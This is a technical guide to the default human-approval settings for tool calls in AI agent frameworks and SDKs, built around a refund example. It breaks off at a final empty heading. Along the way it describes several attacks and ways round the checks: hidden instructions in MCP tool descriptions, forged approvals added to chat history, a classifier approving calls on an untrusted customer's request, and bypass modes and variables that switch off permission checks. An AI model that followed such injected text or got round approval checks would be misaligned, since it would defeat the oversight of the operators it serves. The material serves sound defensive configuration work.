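Letta describes tools that run on the client as "implicitly approval gated" because the server can't execute them and has to hand the call to the developer's program. The program can ask a person before running the call, but it can also run every call without asking, so "approval gated" doesn't mean that a person has approved anything. Letta's own app, command-line tool and Agent SDK use a separate client-side permissions system, so the server's default does not describe them.

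Some of these options are recent. The Laravel AI SDK, for the PHP web framework Laravel, added tool approval in version 0.10.0, released on July 21, according to Laravel News' *Laravel AI SDK Adds Human in the Loop Tool Approval*. Before that, an agent that had started calling tools ran to completion, with no way for a person to step in. Developers now turn on approval for each tool separately by marking its class as `Approvable` and adding a supporting trait. The tool then waits for approval, while unmarked tools run as before. Products built on earlier releases have no built-in approval step, so developers who want one must upgrade or write their own.

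### The defaults side by side

The last column applies once the developer has switched approval on for some other tool.

| Framework | Version or date | With nothing set | Name of the option | Unlisted tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, `create_agent` | October 2026 (1.4.6 or later) | Tool runs | `HumanInTheLoopMiddleware`, with `interrupt_on` | Run |
| AI SDK | 7 | Tool with an `execute` function runs | `toolApproval` | Run |
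| Chat SDK, `createChatTools` | Autumn 2026 | Write tools and `getUser` wait; other tools run | `requireApproval` | Approval-gated tools still wait |
| Strands Agents | October 2026 | Tool runs | `HumanInTheLoop`, with `allowed_tools` | Wait |
| Agno, MCP tools | October 2026 | Tool runs | `requires_confirmation_tools` | Run |
| Letta, server tools | October 2026 | Tool runs | `default_requires_approval`; `requires_approval` for one agent | Run |
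| Laravel AI SDK | 0.10.0 | Tool runs | `Approvable` | Run |

A developer using Microsoft Agent Framework, its predecessor AutoGen, Google's ADK, CrewAI or Pydantic AI should run the refund test on the installed release before relying on any approval step. The pattern in the table is a reasonable first guess for these frameworks, but even two libraries from the same company can have opposite defaults, as the Chat SDK shows.

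## How OpenAI's API and its SDKs differ on the same setting

OpenAI's Responses API and the JavaScript version of its Agents SDK also have opposite defaults, in this case for the same setting. Programs use the Responses API to send requests to OpenAI's models, and the SDK calls that same API. If a developer connects a remote MCP server and leaves out the approval option, the API returns an approval request before each tool call, while the JavaScript SDK, according to its April 2026 guide, lets the tool run without approval.

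Suppose the shop's payments server, with its `find_order` and `issue_refund` tools, is reachable over the internet, and a customer wants an $80 refund on order 1042. The developer tries OpenAI's API and each of its SDKs in turn, without ever setting an approval option.

### The Responses API requests approval

In the API, the server is one entry in the list of tools:

```python
client.responses.create(
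    model="gpt-6-astra",
    input="Refund $80 on order 1042.",
    tools=[{"type": "mcp",
            "server_label": "shop_payments",
            "server_url": SHOP_MCP_URL}],
)
```

OpenAI's systems connect to the server themselves, so the call to `issue_refund` never reaches the developer's loop. An approval step therefore has to come from OpenAI, and the option for it is `require_approval`. According to OpenAI's *MCP servers*, the guide to this feature, the API by default requests approval before it shares any data with a remote server. For the refund, it would return an item like this one:

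```
{"type": "mcp_approval_request",
 "id": "mcpr_68a6",
 "name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": "{\"order\": \"1042\", \"amount\": 80}",
 "server_label": "shop_payments"}
```

The application replies with a second request containing an `mcp_approval_response` item with the same ID and a yes or no. Each reply covers one call. The API can't check whether a person made the decision, so an application can approve every call automatically.

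The API requires approval for every call by default, including reads, more to protect data than to prevent dangerous actions. The server's operator writes the tool definitions and so decides which arguments the model should fill in. OpenAI points out that these may include data the developer would rather not share. If the payments server added a `customer_notes` argument to `find_order`, the model might fill it with whatever the customer had written. A rule that required approval only for writes would miss this, because looking up an order is a read.

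Approval doesn't cover the first contact with the server. The API fetches the tool list before the model can call anything, and the tool descriptions go into the model's context. A malicious server can put hidden instructions in those descriptions, and the model will have processed them before the first approval request arrives.

Developers can set `require_approval` to `"always"` or `"never"`, or pass an object that lists the tools that may skip approval. Listing only `find_order` should leave `issue_refund` waiting. (In *Response API*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that an empty list switched off approval for everything.)

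The API also keeps a better record than MCP does. Each completed call appears as an `mcp_call` item with an `approval_request_id` field, which is null in the guide's sample of a call that skipped approval. An auditor could use this field to tell which calls went through an approval request, but not who or what approved them.

### The JavaScript SDK does not

The JavaScript Agents SDK has a helper function for the same feature:

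```ts
const agent = new Agent({
  name: 'Support agent',
  instructions: 'Help customers with their orders.',
  tools: [hostedMcpTool({
    serverLabel: 'shop_payments',
    serverUrl: SHOP_MCP_URL,
  })],
});
```

The Responses API still makes the call to the payments server. But the April 17, 2026 edition of OpenAI's SDK guide gives `'never'` as the default for `requireApproval`, so the refund goes out without an approval request. Since the API would request approval if it received no value, the SDK presumably sends `"never"` when the developer leaves the setting out. A Japanese edition from May still presents approval as an optional flow for sensitive operations.

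The guide gives no reason for the difference. One plausible reason is convenience, because a first program can then get its answer from a single `run` call without approval code.

Each guide can be accurate about its own layer and still mislead a developer who builds on the other. Someone who learns from the API guide that OpenAI requests approval by default, and then writes the agent with the JavaScript SDK, will expect refunds to wait for approval. Nothing in the project's code shows otherwise, and searching it for `never` before launch won't help, because the value is inside the SDK.

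The option's spelling adds to the risk because the SDK doesn't document the API's name for it. If a developer copies `require_approval: "always"` from the API guide into `hostedMcpTool`, TypeScript's checker should reject it. But plain JavaScript allows extra properties, so the SDK would probably ignore the setting and apply `'never'`.

The SDK uses the `onApproval` callback passed to `hostedMcpTool` only when the `requireApproval` option requires an approval decision. For example, a developer might write a callback that rejects refunds above $50. If they forget to set `requireApproval`, the callback never runs and an $800 refund goes through.

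The SDK changes often, so the LangChain test is worth repeating on the installed version, with a harmless server connected and the option left out. If the model called a tool and `result.interruptions` is empty, the SDK did not pause. Setting the option to `'always'` in the code avoids relying on the default.

### The Python SDK leaves the value to the API

In Python the developer passes the API's own tool entry to a class called `HostedMCPTool`:

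```python
HostedMCPTool(tool_config={
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "shop_payments",
    "server_url": SHOP_MCP_URL,
})
```

In OpenAI's Python reference from February 2026, the class has only two fields, `tool_config` and an optional approval callback that is empty by default. Neither sets an approval value. Unless the SDK adds one when it builds the request, the API's default applies and the refund waits for approval.

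The surrounding documentation doesn't make this obvious. The class description says the model will list and call tools "without requiring a round trip back to your code", which is true only if the API doesn't request approval. OpenAI's April 2026 guide to approvals in Python tells developers to set `"always"` to force a review and `"never"` for trusted servers, but doesn't say what happens if they set neither.

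A team that translates its support agent line by line from Python to JavaScript can lose the approval step on refunds, because the Python program relied on the default and had no approval setting to translate.

### Servers that the developer's own program calls

Both SDKs can also connect to an MCP server from the developer's program instead of from OpenAI's systems. Some developers do this to make the calls themselves, and others because the server is on a private network, although the Responses API can also reach a private server through OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* makes the developer's runtime responsible for approvals in this arrangement, so the API's default doesn't protect these calls.

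The Python classes for such servers, `MCPServerStdio`, `MCPServerSse` and `MCPServerStreamableHttp`, also accept a `require_approval` option. OpenAI describes it as the way to gate tool calls, which implies that calls run without approval if the developer leaves it out, though the approval guide gives no default value. If so, the same option name has opposite defaults within one SDK. A developer who switches the payments server from `HostedMCPTool` to `MCPServerStreamableHttp` without setting the option, perhaps because the company has moved the server behind a firewall, would stop getting approval requests.

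The JavaScript SDK offers even less. In version 0.8.3, its type declarations for the local server classes include options for timeouts, caching and filtering tools, but none for approval. The SDK converts the server's tools into ordinary function tools. The guide's sample program connects to a server and prints the agent's answer without checking for pending approvals. A tool filter could hide `issue_refund` from the model, but then the agent couldn't issue refunds at all.

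### The Agents API

With the newer Agents API, OpenAI runs the whole agent loop. A developer creates a session and sends it messages. The session is a lasting instance of an agent with its own model, instructions and tools. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, the service finds an MCP server's tools, calls them and returns the results to the agent, so the developer's application does not need to handle each call.

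The September 2026 edition of the guide mentions no approval option for MCP tools. In its worked example, the developer asks the agent to look up customer 123, and the tool returns the customer's name and plan without an approval step. The refund would probably go out without approval too. A developer should check the full list of MCP settings, on the API's reference page for creating a session, before relying on this.

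Neither `allowed_tools` nor `required: true` in the guide can substitute for an approval setting. `allowed_tools` limits which tools the agent can find and call, so it can remove `issue_refund` but can't make it wait for approval. `required: true` makes the agent's turn fail if the server can't start.

### Function tools

A tool that the developer writes as a Python function needs no approval by default. The signature of `function_tool` in OpenAI's Python reference sets `needs_approval` to `False`. If the shop's refund code is a Python function instead of an MCP server, the refund runs as soon as the model calls it.

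The option accepts `True`, which makes every call wait, or a function that decides for each call. The SDK passes this function the run's context, the call's arguments and the call's ID, and the call waits if the function returns `True`. A rule for refunds above $50 would be:

```python
async def over_50(_ctx, params, _call_id) -> bool:
    return params.get("amount", float("inf")) > 50

@function_tool(needs_approval=over_50)
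async def issue_refund(order: str, amount: float) -> str:
    ...
```

A function like this flags only the calls that meet its test. One of OpenAI's samples requires approval for an email if the word "refund" appears in the subject line. An email with the subject "Your money back" would go out without review, even if the word "refund" appeared in its body.

The JavaScript SDK's `needsApproval` works much the same way. OpenAI's first approval example sets it to `true` on a tool that cancels orders, and a longer JavaScript sample sets it to a function on a weather tool. When a call needs approval, both SDKs pause the run and let the application resume it later.

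In Python, `needs_approval` also defaults to `False` for `ShellTool`, which runs shell commands, and `ApplyPatchTool`, which edits files. Both can do more damage than most tools. On the developer's own machine, `ShellTool` needs an executor, a function the developer writes to run the commands. The executor could ask a person first, but the SDK doesn't require it to. Both tools also accept an `on_approval` callback, but as in JavaScript, the SDK calls it only when a call needs approval, so it does nothing if `needs_approval` is left at `False`.

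Approval isn't available for shells that OpenAI hosts, and the SDK raises an error if a developer sets `needs_approval` for one. The error at least keeps the developer from assuming that commands will wait for approval. The older `LocalShellTool` also has no approval option, and OpenAI plans to deprecate it.

According to a comment in the February source code, the fields are ordered to preserve compatibility with programs written for version 0.7.0. This suggests that OpenAI added `needs_approval` after that release, so products still on 0.7.0 or earlier probably don't have it. Because the option defaults to `False`, older programs could upgrade without starting to pause at every tool call.

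### What a developer copies from the quickstart

The API guide describes approval as the default, but as of October 2026 its first example turns approval off by setting `require_approval` to `"never"`. The example searches OpenAI's own documentation server for pages on streaming. Next to the code, OpenAI explains that the example skips approvals for this query of public documentation, and advises readers to use approvals when sharing sensitive data.

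OpenAI added the explanation recently. On September 26, the guide's first example still asked a third party's Dungeons & Dragons server to roll dice, also with `"never"`, and OpenAI did not comment on the setting. The new version is better because it gives a reason and uses OpenAI's own server.

Skipping approval is reasonable in this sample because the documentation server is public, needs no login and offers only read-only tools, so an unwanted call does almost no harm. It also makes the sample much shorter. With approval on, the first response would contain an approval request instead of an answer, and the last line, which prints the answer, would probably print nothing. OpenAI would have to add a second request to the sample in each of seven programming languages.

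This reasoning doesn't fit all of the guide's examples. The September edition also sets `"never"` in samples that read a user's Google Calendar and summarize an earnings report from Dropbox. The Google Calendar sample in OpenAI's guide to the Python SDK does the same. These samples use connectors, which are OpenAI's built-in links to popular services. OpenAI has deprecated them for models released after September 1, 2026. Google and Dropbox already hold the data, and the connectors' tools only read it, so the samples are fairly safe on their own. But once the earnings report is in the model's context, a malicious server added to the same request could try to extract it. If that server is also set to `"never"`, the API won't request approval before sending it the report.

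One September example does leave the option out. It requests a $20 payment link from Stripe's server and is the only sample in that edition that creates anything. Under the API's default, the link should wait for approval, but the sample has no code to answer the approval request. A developer who runs it as printed should therefore get a request and no link, and might be tempted to fix this by pasting in the `"never"` line from the quickstart.

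If a developer copies the quickstart and swaps in the payments server's address, the setting stays at `"never"`. It applies to the whole server, so it covers `issue_refund` and any tool the server's operator adds later. OpenAI warns that servers may change what their tools do without notice. After this edit, only a server-side check, such as Stripe's confirmation, can hold the refund.

The API requires approval by default, so deleting the `"never"` line restores it. The JavaScript SDK defaults to `'never'`, so deleting the line there changes nothing. The first example in the JavaScript guide leaves `requireApproval` out, so a developer who copies it gets no approval step, and the code has no line that a reviewer might question.

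### Codex's automatic review stays in Codex

Applications built on OpenAI's Responses API or Agents SDK do not automatically inherit Codex's Auto-review, although developers who have used Codex may expect them to. OpenAI gives this warning in its advice on cybersecurity agents, but its wording covers any application built on either product.

OpenAI advises giving a separate reviewer the exact action the agent proposes and only the context needed to judge it. The reviewer compares the action's target, arguments, caller identity and time with what someone has approved in advance. For a refund, this could mean checking the order, the amount, the customer's account and the shop's refund limit. OpenAI points to Codex's open-source reviewer policy as one model to follow.

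A reviewer like this can't stop a refund if OpenAI's systems call the payments server and the approval option is `"never"`, because the application gets no chance to review the call before it runs. Tool guardrails don't catch the call either, because they run only on the function tools the developer has attached them to. To review hosted MCP calls, the developer has to turn approval on and have the reviewer answer the approval requests.

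The table shows the result at each layer. "First example" means the first relevant sample in OpenAI's guide to that feature, except for the Python `HostedMCPTool`, for which it means the Google Calendar sample.

| Layer | Version or date | Option | If omitted | First example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API, remote MCP server | October 2026 | `require_approval` | API requests approval for each call | `"never"` |
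| JavaScript SDK, `hostedMcpTool` | April 2026 | `requireApproval` | `'never'`, so the tool runs | Omitted |
| Python SDK, `HostedMCPTool` | February 2026 | `require_approval`, inside `tool_config` | SDK sets no value, so the API should request approval | `"never"` |
| JavaScript SDK, local MCP classes | 0.8.3 | None | Tool runs | No option to set |
| Python SDK, local MCP classes | April 2026 | `require_approval` | Tool probably runs | No code sample in the approval guide |
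| Agents API, MCP server | September 2026 | None in the MCP guide | Tool probably runs | No approval setting |
| Python SDK, function tools | February 2026 | `needs_approval` | `False`, so the tool runs | `True`, in the approval guide |
| JavaScript SDK, function tools | Autumn 2026 | `needsApproval` | Tool runs | `true`, in the approval guide |

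## SDKs that deny a tool call nobody has approved

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents on top of its coding agent Claude Code, has a stricter default than most of the libraries above. If the developer sets nothing, it denies calls that need approval, which should include calls to a refund tool. Several other SDKs built from coding agents have a similar default.

### Why these SDKs start stricter

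Like Vercel's Chat SDK, a coding agent's SDK comes with its own tools. Its makers know that some of these tools run shell commands and overwrite files, and they have already sorted the tools by risk because the agent itself needed it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a tiered system in Claude Code, which the SDK inherits, where the type of tool determines whether a call requires approval.

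In a terminal, a tool call that needs approval produces a prompt. A program built on the SDK may have nobody at a terminal to answer one, so the call has to be handled another way. According to the documentation for Qoder, another coding agent, when its permission system returns `ask`, the terminal shows a prompt, a headless run denies the call because nobody is there to answer, and the SDK passes the call to the developer's approval callback, `canUseTool`.

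### The six steps in the Claude Agent SDK

Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed order. A step can settle the call, send it to the callback, or pass it on. As of November 2026, Anthropic lists these steps:

1. **Hooks.** These are functions or commands that the developer registers to run before a tool. A hook can deny the call outright. If it allows the call, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules.
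2. **Deny rules.** They come from the `disallowed_tools` option or a settings file. A match denies the call in every mode, without consulting the callback.
3. **Ask rules.** They come from settings files, and a match sends the call to the callback, even in the mode that skips other checks.
4. **Permission mode.** This is a setting for the whole session. `bypassPermissions` approves nearly everything that gets this far, `acceptEdits` approves file changes in the working directory, and `default` passes the call on.
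5. **Allow rules.** They come from `allowed_tools` or a settings file. This step also approves a few harmless calls that need no rule, such as reading a file in the working directory.
6. **The `canUseTool` callback.** It decides whatever is left. If there is no callback, Claude Code denies the call.

An MCP server can also affect the third step by setting `anthropic/requiresUserInteraction`, a private field that Claude Code recognizes in a tool's metadata. If the payments server sets it on `issue_refund`, the call goes to the callback even when an allow rule matches. Developers of other hosts have no reason to support the field.

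Suppose the shop's developer builds a support agent without configuring a hook, rule, mode or callback. The working directory holds a returns policy and an old data export, and the developer has written a custom tool called `issue_refund`. The agent makes three calls.

It first tries to read the returns policy. Nothing in the first four steps applies, and the fifth approves the call because the file is in the working directory, so the read runs.

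It then tries the shell command `rm old_export.csv`. The command gets through the first four steps in the same way, but no allow rule matches it and it isn't read-only. With no callback at the last step, Claude Code denies it.

The refund call should be denied in the same way. Anthropic doesn't describe this exact case, but in `default` mode Claude Code denies any call that needs approval, and Anthropic's examples of calls that don't need it are file reads, read-only shell commands and a few built-in tools. By the same reasoning, a custom `find_order` tool would also be denied, even though it only reads. A developer who relies on this behavior should test both tools on the installed version.

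The mode can change two of the three results, as the table shows for a session with no rules and no callback.

| Mode | Read the returns policy | `rm old_export.csv` | `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `default` | Runs | Denied | Denied |
| `acceptEdits` | Runs | Runs | Denied |
| `dontAsk` | Runs | Denied | Denied |
| `auto` | Runs | A classifier decides | A classifier decides |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Runs |

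Despite its name, `acceptEdits` approves `rm` on files in the working directory as well as edits. A sixth mode, `plan`, is for producing a plan before changing anything.

"Nothing configured" also means nothing in the settings files. The SDK reads the project's `.claude/settings.json` by default, so an allow rule or starting mode that a colleague checked in for terminal use can also apply to the agent. If that file sets `acceptEdits`, the deletion goes through even though the program's code sets no mode. A developer can prevent this by setting `setting_sources` to a list that leaves out `"project"`.

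### When a telemetry setting changed who approved calls

Sessions haven't always started in the mode called `default`. A November 2025 copy of Anthropic's *SDK Permissions* lists only four modes, without `auto` and `dontAsk`. In `auto` mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most calls in place of a person and allows or blocks each one.

Anthropic made this mode the default in its own product in stages. It announced the change for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14 (Anthropic, 2026, release note), then extended it to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider on September 28 (Anthropic, 2026, changelog).

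The next day's release extended the change to some runs with no user present. Python Agent SDK sessions with no mode set, and `claude -p` runs, now started in `auto` mode if they used a third-party model provider or had telemetry turned off. On October 16, Anthropic moved these runs back to `default` mode. The change also covered the whole Agent SDK and fresh installs. According to Anthropic, from Claude Code v2.1.302 onward, SDK runs with no mode set start in `default` mode and deny calls that need approval unless a rule, hook, callback or permission prompt tool approves them.

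None of the affected runs fetched feature flags, which are switches that a program downloads from its maker. Runs that fetched flags presumably took their starting mode from them, while the others used the value built into the release.

For about two and a half weeks, the same program could therefore run under two different levels of supervision. A developer might have tested the support agent on a laptop connected directly to Anthropic's API, seen Claude Code deny the refund, and concluded that refunds were safe. If the company then deployed the same code on Amazon Bedrock, a classifier could have approved the refund. Turning off telemetry for privacy reasons could have had the same effect. Neither change looks like a decision about approvals, and a reviewer who searched the code for approval settings would have found none.

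On third-party providers, `auto` mode works only with newer models, and a session that can't use it starts in `default` mode. After an upgrade to a supported model, a classifier could therefore have judged tool calls that would previously have been denied.

A classifier may also be unreliable for deciding whether to allow refunds. Anthropic designed it to block actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow hostile text. It uses the user's messages to determine what they asked for, but in a support product the "user" is often the customer, who has just asked for a refund. Anthropic's *Permission policies*, written for the company's hosted agent service, warns that if developers relay text from an untrusted person as a user message, the server treats it as the developer's own intent and may allow a call because of it. The Agent SDK's classifier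 reads user messages too, so the same caution probably applies.

Developers on older releases can set the mode explicitly by passing `permission_mode="default"`. This is still worthwhile after v2.1.302, because it records the choice in the code and keeps it in place if the starting mode changes later. For those who choose `auto`, the telemetry setting still matters. Since November 6, if telemetry or feature flags are off and Anthropic's server can't review a call, the call leads to a question or a denial on most connections instead of going to an older built-in classifier.

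Interactive Claude Code sessions still start in `auto` mode, so someone who first tries a task in the terminal will see tool calls run that the SDK would deny.

### Snowflake, Qwen Code and Letta

Snowflake's *Handle approvals and user input* describes nearly the same arrangement for the Cortex Code Agent SDK, including the names `canUseTool`, `allowedTools` and `bypassPermissions`. If a call needs a permission check and the developer has supplied no callback, the request fails with an error. Switching the checks off requires both the `bypassPermissions` mode and a second option named `allowDangerouslySkipPermissions`, so one mistaken setting can't do it. However, Snowflake's examples for answering the agent's questions and reviewing its plans end with a line that allows every other tool, so anyone who copies them replaces the strict default with a permissive one.

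The Qwen Code SDK runs read-only tools and denies tools that write, unless an allow list or a callback approves them. Qwen Code describes a chain of checks that ends in an automatic denial, and the package's README, reproduced on Socket's page for the package, gives the same rule. The SDK also denies a call if the callback takes longer than 60 seconds. Denying the call is safe, but it means a refund fails if a manager needs two minutes to check the order, so a callback that asks a person needs a longer limit.

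Letta's server runs tools without approval by default, but its Agent SDK has a separate approval system. The SDK's default mode, `standard`, sends calls that need approval to `canUseTool`. Letta's *Permissions* doesn't state what happens to such a call if the developer hasn't written the callback, so this case is worth testing. Unlike Qwen Code, which has a short time limit, the SDK keeps a request pending until the callback returns, and an application that loses its connection can recover the request later.

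The `allowedTools` setting has different meanings in different SDKs. In the Claude, Snowflake and Qwen Code SDKs, listing a tool there approves its calls in advance. In Letta's SDK, the setting controls which tools the agent has, and calls to them may still need approval. A developer who moves from Letta to Claude and keeps `issue_refund` on the list, intending only to give the agent the tool, would approve every refund in advance.

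### Anthropic's API has no approval step for MCP tools

A developer can also use Claude without the Agent SDK by sending requests to the Messages API, Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Responses API. The Messages API's MCP connector lets Anthropic's systems call a remote MCP server directly. OpenAI requests approval for such calls by default, but Anthropic offers no approval option. Anthropic's *MCP connector* lists only two settings for each tool: `enabled`, which is true by default, and `defer_loading`, which controls when the model receives the tool's description.

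The refund therefore runs on Anthropic's side, and the response contains both the call and its result. If developers want a person to confirm changes, Anthropic recommends disabling the tools that make them. Developers can then give the model a replacement `issue_refund` function that runs in their application, where code can ask a manager for approval before contacting the payments company.

Disabling tools by name has the same weakness as LangChain's mapping. If a developer misspells a name, the API logs a warning on Anthropic's side but returns no error, and the real tool stays enabled. Tools the server adds later are also enabled. Setting `enabled` to false for the whole server and switching on individual tools is safer, because a misspelled name then leaves a tool off. A beta feature also lets developers pin the server's tool list, so later additions never reach the model.

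Managed Agents, the hosted service for which Anthropic wrote the warning about user messages, treats the same server differently. Both products accept this entry:

```
{"type": "mcp_toolset", "mcp_server_name": "shop_payments"}
```

The entry lets the refund run in the Messages API, but in Managed Agents, where MCP tools default to `always_ask`, the session waits indefinitely for an answer before running it. Anthropic explains that this default keeps tools newly added to a server from running without approval. The service's built-in tools, including the shell, default to `always_allow`, so Managed Agents runs a shell command that deletes a file, while the Agent SDK denies it. The two may differ because the hosted service normally runs commands in an environment separate from the developer's computer.

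That default depends on how someone creates the agent. Since November 4, Claude Code's guided setup for Managed Agents has given the built-in tools the `auto` policy, under which the server evaluates each call. Anthropic says this matches its web console. An agent created through the API with no policy still gets `always_allow`.

| Product | Version or date | With nothing set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | Claude Code v2.1.302 or later | Harmless reads run; calls needing approval are denied |
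| Claude Code, interactive | v2.1.283 or later | Classifier reviews most calls |
| Messages API, MCP connector | Autumn 2026 | MCP tools run, with no approval option |
| Managed Agents, MCP tools | November 2026 | Wait for approval |
| Managed Agents, built-in tools | November 2026 | Run, if created through the API |
| Cortex Code Agent SDK | Undated guide | Calls needing approval fail with an error |
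| Qwen Code SDK | Undated guide | Reads run; write tools are denied |
| Letta Agent SDK | Undated guide | Calls needing approval go to the callback; no stated result without one |

### What the strict default costs

Denying by default breaks unattended jobs until somebody writes rules for them. Suppose the shop wants an agent to go through open complaints each night, look up the orders and draft replies. On the first night, Claude Code denies `find_order`. The model can carry on after a denial, so the run may not crash, and staff might find a summary but no drafts. The developer then allows `find_order`, but on the second night the agent isn't allowed to write its files.

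Setting `bypassPermissions` stops the denials with one line. Snowflake lists CI pipelines, the automated jobs that test and release software, among the places to use such a mode, and Qwen Code recommends its equivalent, `yolo`, for pipelines in isolated environments. A sandbox or other isolated environment does little to stop a refund, though. The bypass mode also covers every tool, so a developer who uses it only to stop the denials of `find_order` also approves `issue_refund`.

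Anthropic warns that an allow list doesn't restrict `bypassPermissions` mode. With `allowed_tools=["Read"]` set, Claude Code still approves shell commands and file edits, because the list only adds approvals. Subagents, the helper agents that a session can start, also inherit the mode.

Anthropic has put some limits on bypass mode. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in this mode as the root user outside a recognized sandbox. If it recognizes a command that would delete a home directory or the whole disk, it still asks for approval or denies the command. But since v2.1.311, users can switch off this deletion check with a variable named `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. The variable suggests that some users found the last remaining prompt a nuisance, which supports the worry that a strict default drives people to remove it altogether, though it doesn't show how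 many do so.

### Narrow rules and a mode that never asks

Developers don't have to choose between a failing job and no checks. For CI, Anthropic recommends `dontAsk`, a mode in which Claude Code denies whatever would otherwise lead to a prompt, together with allow rules for the calls the job needs. For the nightly drafts, with `find_order` on a server named `shop`, the settings could be:

```python
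options = ClaudeAgentOptions(
    permission_mode="dontAsk",
    allowed_tools=[
        "mcp__shop__find_order",
        "Edit(/drafts/**)",
    ],
)
```

The agent can look up orders and write files in the `drafts` folder. Claude Code denies `issue_refund`, and staff can issue the refunds in the morning.

`default` mode without a callback would have much the same result. But if a colleague later added a callback that approves everything, perhaps copied from a sample, `default` mode would let the refunds through, while `dontAsk` mode would never call the callback. A mod, which is a plugin that changes how Claude Code itself works, can still approve some calls, even in `dontAsk` mode.

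Developers need to write these rules carefully. `mcp__shop__*` would approve every tool on the server, including `issue_refund` and anything added later. A bare `*` approves nothing, because Claude Code ignores it. `Edit(...)` covers all the built-in tools that write files, but a rule such as `Write(/drafts/**)` matches no call. In an allow list, this mistake causes a denial that the developer will soon notice, but in a deny list it leaves the folder unprotected without causing an error that would reveal the problem.

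A rule can also permit more than it appears to. Anthropic says that a deny rule for a folder stops Claude's file tools and common shell commands from writing there, but doesn't stop a script that opens the files itself. A rule that allows `npm test` allows whatever the project's test script does, so an agent that can edit the script can change what the rule permits.

The rules are easiest to write for a job that does the same things every night, because a few supervised runs show which calls it needs. An agent told to fix whatever is broken in a codebase may need a command that nobody foresaw. Its developer has to accept some failed runs, have a person available to answer approval requests, or let a classifier decide.

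## Switching approval on

A developer can make refunds wait for a person's approval with one setting: `needs_approval=True` in OpenAI's Python SDK, `True` in LangChain's mapping, or `'user-approval'` in AI SDK. The developer still has to supply the person, a way to show them the request, and usually a deadline. Refunds then wait until the developer's own code collects a decision and passes it back. Microsoft makes whoever calls an agent built with its Agent Framework responsible for collecting and returning the decision.

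### Pausing and resuming a refund

Suppose the model asks to refund $80 on order 1042. OpenAI's Agents SDK checks the tool's approval rule and looks for a stored decision on this call. If the call needs approval and has no decision, the SDK holds it and, at the end of the turn, returns the paused run with its pending calls in `interruptions`. The application then takes over:

```python
result = await Runner.run(agent, "Refund $80 on order 1042.")
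while result.interruptions:
    state = result.to_state()
    for item in result.interruptions:
        if await ask_manager(item.name, item.arguments):
            state.approve(item)
        else:
            state.reject(item)
    result = await Runner.run(agent, state)
```

The code needs a loop because the resumed run may request another approval. The developer has to write `ask_manager`. In OpenAI's Python sample, the equivalent function reads an answer from the terminal and rejects the call unless it is "y" or "yes". This works for a developer at a keyboard, but a shop's manager is somewhere else and may not answer until the next day.

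For longer waits, `state.to_string()` turns the paused run into text that the application can store in a database, and `RunState.from_string()` rebuilds the run from that text. The text includes the application's context data, so OpenAI advises against keeping secrets in that data. A stored run may stop matching the code if the team changes its tools or upgrades the SDK while the refund is waiting for approval. For the JavaScript SDK, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with each paused run and installing two versions of the SDK side by side, so old runs resume on the old code.

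LangChain saves the paused run in its checkpointer, and the developer has to provide a thread ID to find it again:

```python
config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "order-1042"}}
agent.invoke({"messages": [{"role": "user",
    "content": "Refund $80 on order 1042."}]}, config)

# later, once the manager has answered
agent.invoke(Command(resume={
    "decisions": [{"type": "approve"}]}), config)
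```

A different thread ID would start an empty conversation, so the application has to keep the ID with the request. LangChain recommends `InMemorySaver`, the checkpointer in the earlier example, only for tests and prototypes. A production system needs a checkpointer backed by a database.

In LangChain's default batched mode, the application returns its decisions in the same order as the pending calls. If it mixes up two refunds, it could approve the one the manager rejected. Per-call mode avoids this by matching each answer to an ID. But if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still appear as pending. Answering those requests again would issue the refunds twice. LangChain advises checking the answers first or sending them one at a time.

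Developers can also write their own pause with the `interrupt()` function of LangGraph, the library underneath LangChain's agents. LangChain warns that when the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the whole step instead of continuing from the line that paused. If the step emails the customer "We are reviewing your refund" before it pauses, the customer gets the email twice.

AI SDK uses the message history as its saved state. Between the two calls described earlier, the application answers the `tool-approval-request` by adding a response to that history:

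```ts
messages.push({
  role: 'tool',
  content: [{
    type: 'tool-approval-response',
    approvalId: request.approvalId,
    approved: await askManager(request),
  }],
});
const finalResult = await agent.generate({ messages });
```

In AI SDK's standard chat setup, the user's browser sends the chat history with each request, so a customer could add an approval for their own refund. AI SDK checks the tool's input and the approval rule again before running the tool, but a well-formed forgery can pass both checks. To prevent this, the developer can set `experimental_toolApprovalSecret`, which makes the server sign each approval request and reject any approval without a valid signature. This setting is off by default, even when approval is on.

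An ordinary AI SDK agent runs in memory, so a server crash can also lose its work. Vercel's *WorkflowAgent* describes a version that runs inside a durable workflow, where an approval request survives a restart. Changing the signing secret still invalidates pending requests, so the team has to keep the old secret until someone has answered them.

### What the reviewer can decide

The developer first has to decide which calls reach the manager, and can often use a condition on the arguments, like the earlier $50 rules. In Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework, the developer can mark a tool `requires_approval=True` or have its code raise an `ApprovalRequired` exception after checking the arguments, according to Pydantic. Mastra, a TypeScript agent framework, requires approval if its agent-level approval function fails, according to its documentation, so such a failure causes extra prompts instead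 of unreviewed refunds.

In OpenAI's guides, a reviewer can approve or reject a call. LangChain, Pydantic AI and the Claude Agent SDK also let the reviewer change the arguments, so a manager could reduce the $80 refund to $40. LangChain warns that a large edit may lead the model to call the tool again. The agent might then try to refund the other $40. To make this less likely, LangChain by default adds a note to the result explaining that a reviewer replaced the call.

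A rejection works better with a reason. Without one, the model may try the refund again. AI SDK suggests adding an instruction not to retry. A reason such as "The return window closed in May" also gives the agent an explanation to pass on to the customer.

The manager's answer normally applies to one call. In OpenAI's SDKs, `always_approve=True` (`alwaysApprove` in JavaScript) extends it to every later call to that tool in the same run, whatever the amount. The SDK saves this decision with the paused run.

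Pydantic's *Handle Deferred Tool Calls* gives an example in which code approves refunds up to $100 and denies the rest. The code accurately records `refund-policy` as the source of the decision, but Pydantic AI doesn't check that field, so the same code could record a manager's name instead.

### When nobody answers

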